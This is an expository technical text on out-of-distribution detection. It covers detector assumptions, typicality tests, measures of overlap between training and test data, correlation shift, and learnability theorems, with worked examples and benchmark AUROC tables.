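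A detector that flags inputs for which a classifier's predicted class probabilities have a high entropy $H$ also implies an alternative, $q(x) \propto e^{H} p(x)$. With ten classes, $e^H$ runs from 1 for a certain prediction to 10 for one that gives every class equal probability. The implied OOD data are therefore reference data reweighted toward the hard cases, which get up to ten times as much weight as inputs with certain predictions. This alternative puts no probability outside the support of the reference, so it seems a poor model of OOD inputs such as airplane images given to a cat-dog classifier.

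The assumptions show up in test results. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several methods on a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. Three of them have these AUROCs:

| OOD data | Density alone | Background ratio | Compressed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
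| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Density alone detects noise perfectly, which is the alternative it assumes, but does much worse than chance on digits. Compressed length does well on digits but fails on noise, because noise hardly compresses, which makes $2^{-L(x)}$ tiny. A team would have dropped the background ratio after testing only on house numbers, but kept it after testing only on noise.

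Likelihood regret fine-tunes the model on each new input and measures how much its fit improves, so in effect every input gets its own alternative. One version did well throughout the comparison, scoring at least 0.961 on all eight OOD datasets, but another, which tunes a different part of the model, scored between 0.589 and 0.795. Somebody has to limit the tuning, since a model that could adapt without limit would fit any image perfectly, and choosing this limit has much the same effect as choosing $q$.

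### Why no detector works against every alternative

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which alternatives are relevant, so a better stand-in can't solve the problem completely.

To see why, suppose we rank the reference images by any detector's OOD scores, with no ties. Let $q_{low}$ produce only images from the lower half of the ranking, and $q_{high}$ only images from the upper half. A random image from $q_{low}$ never scores higher than a reference image from the upper half, and scores higher than one from the lower half about half the time. The AUROC for $q_{low}$ is therefore 0.25, while the AUROC for $q_{high}$ is 0.75. The two average to 0.5 because an equal mixture of $q_{low}$ and $q_{high}$ is the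 reference itself. Reversing the scores would swap the two results.

Ignoring $q_{low}$ may be reasonable, since it consists of unusually ordinary photographs, like the batch from the supplier who discards everything else, but doing so makes an assumption about the alternative. The theorem means that "detects OOD data" is an incomplete claim unless the alternative is specified. It doesn't make detection hopeless, and whether a detector can learn its task from samples is a separate question.

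The same paper attributes the house-number result to errors in the density model. Le Lan and Dinh trace this disagreement to an assumption about overlap. If house numbers are impossible under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, their true density is zero and the model is plainly wrong. But adding even the slightest random noise to the pixels makes the true density positive everywhere, and the error is no longer obvious. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also offers an explanation that doesn't require a bad model.

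The mixture with one house number in $10^{100}$ images suggests that the disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to. The mixture is wrong if house numbers are impossible, but no realistic test set of CIFAR-10 photographs would reveal the error, and removing it would barely lower the training loss. Even if the problem is misestimation, there is little reason to expect ordinary training on more photographs to fix it.

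### Testing for typical data

Typicality tests are the main attempt to do without an alternative. A draw from a 3,072-dimensional standard bell curve almost always lands about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from the centre, even though the density is highest *at* the centre. An input can therefore be suspicious because its density is too high. In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed to compute

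$$\hat\varepsilon = \left|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \mathbb{H}[p]\,\right|$$

for a batch of $M$ inputs, where the entropy $\mathbb{H}[p]$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ under the reference. They flag the batch if $\hat\varepsilon$ is larger than nearly all the values from batches of held-out reference data. This requires no OOD data at all.

For $N(0,1)$, the statistic is half the distance between the average of $x^2$ and 1. A batch of 100 values from the narrower distribution $N(0,0.1^2)$ has a statistic of about 0.50, while only 5% of reference batches exceed 0.14, so the test easily detects the difference. A single value near zero also gives about 0.50, but the 5% limit for single values is 1.42, so the test never flags it. A single image can be enough for the test because it contains thousands of numbers, which work rather like a batch.

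But the test can't detect an alternative whose values have the same average log density under the reference as the reference's own values. For example, the average of $x^2$ under $N(0.6, 0.8^2)$ is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, the same as for the reference. After a thousand values, the sample mean would reveal the change, but the typicality statistic would still be close to zero. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this kind for alternatives whose typical set lies inside that of the reference. The statistic also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we record darts by area, every dart has the same density and the statistic is always zero.

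A recent method looks at more than the density. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use a continuous normalizing flow, a model that turns random noise into images by a reversible process. Running it backwards turns an image into 3,072 numbers. If the image came from the reference and the model is accurate, these should look like independent draws from $N(0,1)$. One statistic checks whether the numbers follow the bell curve, and another checks whether they form repeating patterns. An image's OOD score depends on whichever result is more unusual. Some of the AUROCs were:

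| Reference | OOD data | Density | Compressed length | Typicality | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

Typicality did worse than chance at distinguishing faces from the CIFAR-10 reference images. The densities of the faces overlapped those of the reference images and were more concentrated, so the faces looked *more* typical than the reference images did. The new method did better but was far from reliable. Across 19 kinds of image corruption, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality, although typicality was better at detecting changed contrast and added random noise.

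The researchers had good reason to shrink the faces to the size of CIFAR-10 images instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images. In earlier work by other researchers, a detector's AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when the larger images were shrunk instead. Most of that detector's apparent success had come from the blur that enlarging creates, so "faces" did not fully describe the alternative.

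The new method can control false alarms using reference data alone, because that rate doesn't depend on OOD data. To detect OOD images, it still assumes that they will disturb one of the two statistics. Bomatter and colleagues accept that no single test finds every form of dependence. Suppose the second half of the 3,072 numbers repeated the first half with random signs. Each number would still follow the bell curve and no two would be correlated, but no genuine draw would look like this. The method also wrongly flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain backgrounds, which the model fails to turn into proper noise.

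A user who is worried about a particular change, such as a new scanner or an unknown disease, should test the detector on examples of that change, because a detector can have the promised false alarm rate of 5% and still miss every one of them.

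## Measuring partial overlap between training and test data

A new scanner or a new disease usually changes only some of the scans a hospital sees, so we need to measure how much of the new data still resembles the training data. In the simplest example, each input is a single number, the training data are uniform between 0 and 10, and the test data are uniform between 6 and 16. Then 40% of the test points, those between 6 and 10, lie in the training support, and the rest lie outside it.

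Whether this test set is OOD depends on the definition. If any difference in distribution counts, the whole set is OOD. The support definition applies to single points, and 60% of them are OOD under it. Definition 1 allows no overlap of positive mass, so the set isn't OOD under that definition.

The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same region $A$:

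$$TV(p,q) = \max_A \lvert P(A) - Q(A)\rvert = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \lvert p(x) - q(x)\rvert\,dx.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the example, the region above 10 has probability 0.6 under the test distribution and 0 under the reference, so the distance is 0.6.

The total variation distance is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which distribution extends beyond the other. With the same reference, three test distributions compare as follows:

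| Test data uniform between | Test points in the training support | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 16 | 40% | 0.6 |
| 0 and 2 | 100% | 0.8 |
| 0 and 50 | 20% | 0.8 |

The last two ranges are the same distance from the training data, but a model trained on inputs between 0 and 10 has covered all of the first and only a fifth of the second. The share of test points inside the training support is more useful than this distance for judging whether a model has seen such inputs.

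That share also limits what we can infer from old test results. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of held-out points between 6 and 10, and the relation between input and label hasn't changed. Its error on the new test set is then $0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6\,e$, where $e$ is its unknown error above 10. This total could be anywhere from 2% to 62%. To narrow the range, we need either labelled data from above 10 or an assumption about how the relation continues there.

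### Familiar features in unfamiliar combinations

Checking an input's features one at a time can miss an unusual combination. Suppose the shelter measures each dog's length and weight in standard deviations from the average, and the two follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, so longer dogs are usually heavier. One new dog is at (2, 2), so it is long and heavy. Another is at (2, −2), so it is equally long but very light. The two dogs look equally ordinary when each feature is checked separately, because about 5% of dogs are at least this far from the average on each feature.

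The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average after taking the correlation $\rho$ into account. For two features in these units, it is

$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

This gives about 4 for the heavy dog and 80 for the light one. About 12% of dogs from the reference distribution are at least as far out as the heavy dog, but only about four in $10^{18}$ are as far out as the light one.

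Small gaps in each feature can also combine into a large one. If 95% of the test data fall within the training range on each of $d$ independent features, the share that falls within range on all of them is $0.95^d$. This is 60% for 10 features and 8% for 50. For 95% of the test data to fall within range on all 50 features, the share on each feature would have to be about 99.9%.

These figures are only illustrations, because real features are seldom independent. If 95% of points are in range on each of 10 features, the share in range on all 10 can be anywhere from 50%, when no point is out of range on more than one feature, to 95%, when the same points are out of range on every feature. With 50 features, it can be anywhere from 0% to 95%. Reporting each feature's overlap separately therefore gives little information about the overlap of the data as a whole.

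### Why more features mean less overlap

Statisticians face the same problem when they compare patients who received a treatment with patients who didn't, because they need patients of each kind in both groups. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more about each patient usually makes it more plausible that the comparison is fair, but also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment, which reduces the overlap.

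D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out how demanding the overlap condition becomes. Their results carry over to training and test data if one mixes the two sets in equal shares and writes $e(x)$ for the probability that a point $x$ came from the test set. Strict overlap requires

$$\eta \le e(x) \le 1-\eta$$

for some fixed $\eta$ between 0 and 0.5. This is the same as a limit on the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the ratio must stay between 1/9 and 9.

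Strict overlap requires a shared support and a density ratio that stays between two positive bounds. Two different normal distributions never satisfy it, even though both cover the whole real line, because their density ratio exceeds any such bounds far from the centre. This failure can be irrelevant in practice. For $N(0,1)$ and $N(0.1,1)$, the ratio of the second density to the first exceeds 9 only beyond $x = 22$, where nobody will ever see a data point.

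With many features, the condition has serious consequences. If the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the theorem of D'Amour and colleagues implies that the average difference between the training and test means is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)} - 4\right)}.$$

For $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.84 standard deviations with 10 features, but 0.027 with 10,000. Two datasets with many independent features can therefore overlap strictly only if their feature means are almost equal on average. The limit is looser when a few underlying factors cause most of the variation, as when the brightness of a room affects every pixel in a photograph.

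Shifts in many features can together separate two datasets almost completely, even if each shift is too small to notice on its own. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and each test mean is 0.1 standard deviations higher than the training mean. The table shows the total variation distance between the two distributions and how accurately the best possible classifier can guess which set a point came from.

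| Number of features | Total variation distance | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 3,072 | 0.994 | 99.7% |

Analysts often deal with poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping points whose $e(x)$ is too close to 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of points that remain is at most $(1-\text{accuracy})/\eta$, where the accuracy is that of the best possible classifier. In the last row of the table, with $\eta = 0.1$, trimming would leave less than 3% of the data, and a result for those points needn't hold for the rest.

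They also describe a case in which overlap is easier to check. If two sets of photographs differ only in brightness, so that nothing else helps to tell which set a photograph came from once its brightness is known, then strict overlap in brightness guarantees strict overlap in the full images. The analyst can check one number per photograph instead of 3,072, but only if brightness really is the only difference.

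### Ranges and convex hulls

The simplest geometric test is whether each feature falls within its training range. Outside-the-Box, a detector mentioned in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, applies this test by drawing the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training data. A single such box would accept the very light dog, because boxes ignore correlations between features.

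The convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, would usually exclude that dog. Some statisticians use it to check overlap between treated and untreated patients. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of deaths from sepsis, describes a version by King and Zeng that requires each group's patients to lie in the other group's hull. The paper notes that this is hard to satisfy even with a moderate number of features.

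Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation if the new point lies in the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation otherwise. They cite a theorem that, for points spread uniformly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is almost sure to fall outside the hull as $d$ grows unless the number of training points exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$, or about 11 trillion for $d = 100$.

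They then tested real images. A network trained on ImageNet turned each image into 512 features, and the researchers kept 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. These are the shares of test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Dataset | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

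The formula is only a rough guide at these sizes. It gives a threshold of about 1,100 training points for 30 dimensions, but a million ImageNet training images covered only 1% of the test images.

All the images in this table come from the ordinary test sets, which researchers count as in-distribution. With only 30 features, a rule that labels everything outside the hull OOD would therefore mislabel 99% of ImageNet's test images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) similarly notes that high-dimensional data can require extrapolation even when training and test data are i.i.d., because most of the volume lies near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outer 5% of the radius.

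### Does falling outside the hull matter?

Yousefzadeh (2021) found in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of its training set, and *First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem* (2021) confirmed this for MNIST. The distance to the hull is not always negligible. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image is about 3,500 units from the hull in pixel space, while two training images are 4,838 units apart on average and the closest pair is 701 apart.

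Moving a test image to the convex hull of the training set changed the object in the picture, so Yousefzadeh considers the extrapolation significant. But he connects OOD detection only with extrapolation beyond the scope of the training set, not with moderate extrapolation within it. For example, a shoe classifier may extrapolate to a new shoe without being able to recognize a tumour.

The more fundamental objection is that averaging two photographs produces a double exposure, and we wouldn't expect a new photograph to look like that. If someone photographs a chair from the front and from the side, a view from halfway between seems like an obvious case of interpolation, but it isn't a pixel-by-pixel average of the other two.

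Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, developed this objection with experiments. He trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the 128 activations in the last layer before the output. He then used a second network, an autoencoder, to compress these activations to a few numbers and reconstruct them, and fed the reconstruction back into the classifier. If the classifier was still about as accurate, the few numbers had kept the information needed to classify the images.

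Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images, so by the hull definition the classifiers were interpolating. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated such an objection by showing that even for data on a one-dimensional curve, it can take exponentially many training points for new points to fall inside the hull if the curve bends through many dimensions. Their result applies to the hull in the original space, while Bonnasse-Gahot measured the hull after flattening the curve.

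I think both results mostly reflect the number of dimensions, and neither shows whether the test images are unusual. With 50,000 training points, nearly every new draw from the same distribution will be inside the hull in four dimensions and outside it in hundreds of dimensions.

The chance that a new point falls inside the hull can depend heavily on the coordinates. With 1,000 weights from last year, a new animal's weight had a 99.8% chance of falling inside. If the shelter also records the square of each weight, the points $(x, x^2)$ lie on a curve that bends upward, and any average of different points on the curve lies above it. A new point then falls inside the hull only if it exactly repeats an old one, even though squaring a weight adds no information about the animal.

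The hull test can also fail when the training points don't span all the dimensions. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "hyperpolation" for predictions at points outside even the affine hull, which is the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the training points. If every training photograph is grey, for example, a colour photograph requires hyperpolation. The term seems useful for describing an entirely new kind of variation, but a thousand training photographs with 3,072 numbers each span at most 999 dimensions, so almost any new photograph would lie outside their affine hull too. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is useless when there are more dimensions than observations.

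The hull can still be useful as a precaution when there are few features. Engineers sometimes search for the input with the best predicted result, and the search tends to lead to regions where the model is wrong. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes restricting such a search to the hull, or to an enlarged hull if the ordinary one is too conservative. If the hull excludes an input that the model predicts well, the engineers only miss a possible solution.

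### Distance to the training data

The hull also includes empty regions. If the training points form a ring, the ring's centre is inside the hull even though no training data are nearby. A distance test avoids this mistake. The table compares the three tests on a few inputs.

| Input | Range of each feature | Convex hull | Distance to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long but very light dog | Inside | Outside | Far |
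| The centre of a ring | Inside | Inside | Far |
| An ordinary new CIFAR-10 photograph | Almost certainly inside | Outside | Depends on the measure |

Bonnasse-Gahot found that measures of closeness to the training data were more strongly related to accuracy than whether a point was inside the hull. This makes sense, because there is no reason to expect a classifier to fail suddenly at the edge of the hull, and a point deep inside may still be far from any training example.

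Scientists who make maps already use distance in this way. A model might learn to predict soil type from temperature, rainfall and altitude at a few hundred sites, and then fill in a map of a continent. In 2021 Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed marking the "area of applicability", the part of the map where the model's measured accuracy should still hold. Their method scales the predictors and weights them by their importance to the model. For each place on the map, it then finds the distance in predictor space to the nearest training site and divides it by the average distance between training sites.

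The analysts set the threshold by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out some of the sites and testing the model on them. If the held-out sites were up to 0.4 units from the nearest training site, a place at 0.3 is within the area and one at 0.9 is outside it, because the analysts have no evidence about the model's errors that far out. A mountain in another country can be inside the area if its climate resembles that of a training site, while a nearby valley may be outside.

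The method works well when there are a few meaningful predictors, but pixels are harder to handle. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every pixel as much as possible, but a person would hardly notice. Yousefzadeh makes the same point about moving a cat to another part of the picture or changing its colour.

### What "partial manifold overlap" can mean

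People often say that images lie near a manifold and that training and test data partly overlap on it. As a precise example, suppose a chair turns on a turntable in front of a fixed camera. Each photograph has thousands of pixels, but only the angle varies, so the photographs form a closed curve in pixel space. The training angles are distributed uniformly from 0° to 180°, and the test angles uniformly from 90° to 270°.

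All the test photographs lie on the same curve as the training photographs, but only half of them lie on the part that the training data cover. To measure the second kind of overlap, one can compute

$$O_\varepsilon = Q\big(\text{distance from } x \text{ to } M_p \le \varepsilon\big),$$

where $M_p$ is the part of the manifold where the reference puts probability and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Here $O_\varepsilon$ is about 0.5. If $M_p$ were the whole curve, it would be 1. A detector that measures only how far an image lies from the curve would therefore miss every view from behind the chair.

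Two distributions can differ even when $O_\varepsilon = 1$. If 90% of the test photographs showed the chair from near 100°, every test photograph would lie on the covered part, but the densities would be very different. Two distributions can also have manifolds that meet and still not overlap. If each distribution is spread evenly along one of two lines that cross at one point, the crossing has probability zero under both, and the total variation distance is 1.

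In practice nobody knows the manifold, so an analyst has to choose a representation, a distance and $\varepsilon$, and estimate it from a sample. A representation that discards information can make the overlap look larger but never smaller. In the example with uniform distributions, the total variation distance is 0.6. It falls to 0.5 if the analyst records only whether each number is above 5, and to 0 if they record only whether each number is below 20, which makes the overlap appear complete.

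The choice of representation can therefore hide a difference that matters or remove one that doesn't. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) defines interpolation in a network's learned features, so that some points inside the hull of the raw inputs correctly count as extrapolation. A statement such as "80% of the test data overlap with the training manifold" needs to specify the representation and the tolerance.

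The density ratio avoids some of these problems. As in the dart example, it doesn't change when someone rewrites the data in a reversible way, and it accounts for correlations and gaps. For the two uniform distributions, it is 0 below 6, 1 between 6 and 10, and infinite above 10.

But estimating the ratio requires samples of both training and test data, and the estimate is very unreliable where both are sparse. Counting points in cells quickly becomes impractical as features are added, since dividing each of 10 features into five intervals produces almost 10 million cells. A large ratio may also reflect a harmless difference, such as the traces that resizing leaves in photographs.

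### New values and new combinations with labels

A test set can share every feature value with the training set and still differ greatly from it. OoD-Bench, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, distinguishes diversity shift, where some feature values occur in only one of the two datasets, from correlation shift, where values found in both occur with different labels. The uniform example is pure diversity shift, because the densities are equal wherever both distributions have data.

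For an example of correlation shift, suppose cats and dogs each make up half of the shelter's training photographs and half of its test photographs. In the training photographs, 95% of the cats are on blankets and 95% of the dogs are on grass. In the test photographs, 95% of the cats are on grass and 95% of the dogs are on blankets. Each dataset therefore has equal numbers of blanket and grass backgrounds. The total variation distance between the datasets is 0 for species alone and 0 for background alone, but 0.9 for the two combined.

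A classifier that looks only at the background would go from 95% accuracy to 5%, while one that recognizes the animals could do equally well on both sets. The support rule doesn't detect this change, since all four combinations occur in training. Whether it counts as covariate shift, which requires the relation between input and label to stay the same, depends on the representation. That relation stays the same for the whole photograph, which still shows which animal it is. But if the input is only the background, the probability of a cat given a blanket falls from 95% to 5%.

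Yu and colleagues give a numerical example in which one feature causes the label $Y$ and another is a result of it:

$$X_{inv} \sim N(0,E^2), \qquad Y = X_{inv} + N(0,E^2), \qquad X_{sp} = Y + N(0,1).$$

The number $E$ differs between environments. The best slope for predicting $Y$ from $X_{inv}$ alone is always 1. For $X_{sp}$ alone, it is $2E^2/(2E^2+1)$, which is 0.95 when $E = 3$ and 0.33 when $E = 0.5$. Every value of $X_{sp}$ is possible in both environments, but a model that learned the slope for $E = 3$ would make predictions that are much too large when $E = 0.5$.

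The two kinds of shift need different remedies. If test photographs show animals from a new angle, the shelter can collect photographs from that angle. If the backgrounds have switched, more photographs with the old pairing would strengthen the misleading association. The staff would instead need more photographs of cats on grass and dogs on blankets, or a training method that reduces the model's reliance on the background.

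### Photographs with more than one object

It is hard to say whether a photograph of several objects is in-distribution, even if each object is familiar. A cat-dog classifier, for example, has no correct answer for a photograph of a cat next to a dog. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) mentions a more serious case, in which a system that looks for dangerous objects is given a photograph of a knife and a hat. The system may answer "hat" and let the knife through.

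BROAD, a benchmark that tests detectors on five kinds of shift from ImageNet, includes photographs that contain more than one ImageNet category. They come from COCO, a collection of photographs with several labelled objects. Each shows at least two of 17 categories found in both COCO and ImageNet, such as bananas, laptops and umbrellas. From the photographs that met this condition, BROAD uses the 2,000 in which the second-largest category takes up the most space.

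COCO photographs also differ from ImageNet's in other ways, such as camera angle and lighting, so as a control the researchers chose another 2,000 COCO photographs with only one of the categories. The table shows some AUROCs for a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. The ID data for both COCO sets are ImageNet photographs of the 17 categories.

| Detector | Several known categories | One known category |
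|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Mahalanobis distance in early features | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The first detector responds mainly to the extra object, perhaps because the classifier divides its confidence between two labels. The control suggests that the second detector's moderate success comes mostly from detecting the difference between COCO and ImageNet. The third rates photographs with several objects as more ordinary than ImageNet photographs. New combinations of known objects were considerably harder to detect than unknown categories, for which the largest class probability had an average AUROC of 0.91.

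BROAD doesn't test known objects next to unknown ones, such as a dog beside a fox. Its selection rules allow a photograph of a person holding bananas into the control set as a photograph of bananas, although ImageNet has no general category for people. That seems sensible for a fruit classifier. But a shelter that must keep foxes away from dogs would need a separate OOD verdict for each animal, because labeling a photograph of both as "dog" would dangerously omit the fox.

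## What can be detected when the distributions overlap

When two distributions overlap, some inputs could have come from either, and no detector can reliably tell which distribution produced them. In the earlier example, the training data were uniform between 0 and 10 and the test data between 6 and 16. Suppose a new value is equally likely to come from either source. A detector built from both densities correctly classifies every value below 6 or above 10. Between 6 and 10 the densities are equal, so it can do no better than chance. That range contains 40% of the values from each distribution, and the detector misclassifies half of them on average, so the error rate is 20%.

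The same reasoning works for any pair of densities. The best detector assigns each value to the distribution with the higher density, and it errs whenever the value came from the other one. Its error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\int \min(p,q)\,dx = \tfrac{1}{4}\int \big(p+q-\lvert p-q\rvert\big)\,dx = \frac{1-TV(p,q)}{2}.$$

A total variation distance of 0.6 gives the 20% again.

The best possible AUROC for the two intervals is 0.92. If we draw one value from each distribution, the best detector can rank them wrongly only if both fall between 6 and 10. This happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs, and the detector ranks half of those correctly by chance. For other pairs of distributions at a distance of 0.6, the best AUROC can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. It is 0.80, for example, if 60% of the OOD images show airplanes and the other 40% are ordinary draws from a reference that contains no airplanes.

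These limits apply to one value at a time. If ten values all come from the same source, the chance that all ten fall between 6 and 10 is about 0.01%, so the best detector is almost never wrong. The limits also depend on the measurements recorded. Weight can't distinguish a 6 kg fox from a 6 kg cat, but a photo can.

### Learning a detector without OOD data

The calculation assumed that both distributions are known, but people usually have only ID data to train a detector. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out when such training can succeed.

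In their framework, a domain consists of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and the share $\alpha$ of OOD inputs at test time. A domain space is the collection of domains in which an algorithm has to work. The algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID examples and chooses from a set $H$ of classifiers, which give each input either a known label or the extra label "OOD". Detection is learnable if, for some algorithm and some sequence $\epsilon(n)$ that shrinks to zero,

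$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h) \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain $D$ in the space. Here $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of classifier $h$, and the second term is the lowest loss that any classifier in $H$ can approach.

This definition compares the algorithm with the best available classifier, so it already allows for the unavoidable 20%. Overlap causes a different problem because the right way to treat the overlapping region depends on $\alpha$. The table shows the error that even someone who knows both distributions exactly would make on the two intervals.

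| Treatment of values from 6 to 10 | 10% of inputs OOD | 50% OOD | 90% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them all as ID | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| Reject them all as OOD | 36% | 20% | 4% |
| Toss a coin | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Best choice for that share | 4% | 20% | 4% |

No single row matches the last one throughout. ID training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so the algorithm has to choose in the same way whatever the share is. Its expected error is then a straight line in $\alpha$, while the best error rises to 20% and falls again. Fang and colleagues turn this into a "linear condition", which learnability requires when $\alpha$ is unknown:

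$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R^{in}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R^{out}(h).$$

$R^{in}$ and $R^{out}$ are the losses on ID and OOD data, and $R^\alpha$ is their weighted average. For the intervals, the right side is always zero, because accepting everything makes no mistakes on ID data and rejecting everything makes none on OOD data. The left side is 0.2 at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the condition fails.

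Their first impossibility result generalizes the example. It assumes that $\alpha$ can take any value in $[0, 1)$, and that classifiers in $H$ can bring the ID loss and the OOD loss to zero, though not necessarily the same classifier for both. Detection is then unlearnable if at least one domain in the space has a region of positive measure where both densities are positive. If the space includes all possible domains, detection is unlearnable for any $H$ that offers more than one way to divide inputs into ID and OOD.

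When there are several known classes, they may overlap with each other, so the ID loss may not reach zero. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is then learnable in some special cases, even when ID and OOD data overlap. They prove that any such overlap makes detection unlearnable when there is only one known class and the detector is based on a fully connected network or one of the usual confidence scores.

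Even without overlap, detection is unlearnable over all domains with disjoint supports if three conditions hold: for every input, some classifier in $H$ calls it OOD; there is no upper limit on how many inputs a classifier in $H$ can accept as ID; and the VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers can divide into ID and OOD in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally makes a problem learnable.

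The paper also gives conditions under which detection *is* learnable:

- The supports are disjoint and there are only finitely many possible inputs. This requires a large enough network and a loss that never penalizes confusing two known labels more than calling an ID input OOD.
- The inputs are bounded, the space contains finitely many ID distributions, and a "compatibility condition" holds. For each ID distribution and any small tolerance, one classifier must come within that tolerance of the best ID loss and of the best OOD loss for every OOD distribution paired with it.
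- Some classifier in $H$ has zero loss in each domain (the realizability assumption), the set $H$ has a finite Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to several labels, and an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ relative to a fixed measure with a finite total.

The compatibility condition is the most useful of these in practice. If the training data lie between 0 and 10 and every possible OOD distribution lies above 11, rejecting all inputs above 10.5 works for every one of them. If one OOD distribution starts at 6 instead, it overlaps the training data, and no rule works for all of them.

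A finite number of possible inputs is only weak reassurance that detection will work in practice. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR-10 images. When the supports are disjoint, a detector that accepts only inputs it saw in training would satisfy the definition, since it accepts no OOD data and eventually sees all the ID data. But if there are $m$ equally likely ID inputs, it still rejects about 37% of ID data after $m$ training examples.

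Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A follow-up paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), adapts the theory to common evaluation metrics and again finds both impossibility theorems and conditions for success.

### How far apart the distributions have to be

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches less pessimistic results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Under *uniform* learnability, the same number of training examples must be enough for every domain in the space. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm must still eventually stop and return a good detector with high probability, but it may need more examples in some domains than in others.

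They also assume that $\alpha$ is fixed and known, which makes some overlapping domains learnable. For the intervals, someone who knows that 10% of inputs are OOD can reach the lowest possible error, 4%, by accepting everything up to 10. But their main theorems require that zero error be possible, which excludes overlap, so all the rows below assume disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
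|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | If the ID support has a diameter below a known $R$ |
| The ID density or the OOD density is Hölder continuous with known constants | Yes | If the ID support has a diameter below a known $R$ |
| The ID support is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The ID support is convex and the ID distribution has a density, in two or more dimensions | Yes | No, even with a known $R$ |

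A "no" means that no algorithm works for every domain that satisfies the assumption. Hölder continuity limits how abruptly a density $f$ can change by requiring $|f(x)-f(y)| \le C|x-y|^{\gamma}$ for constants $C$ and $\gamma$.

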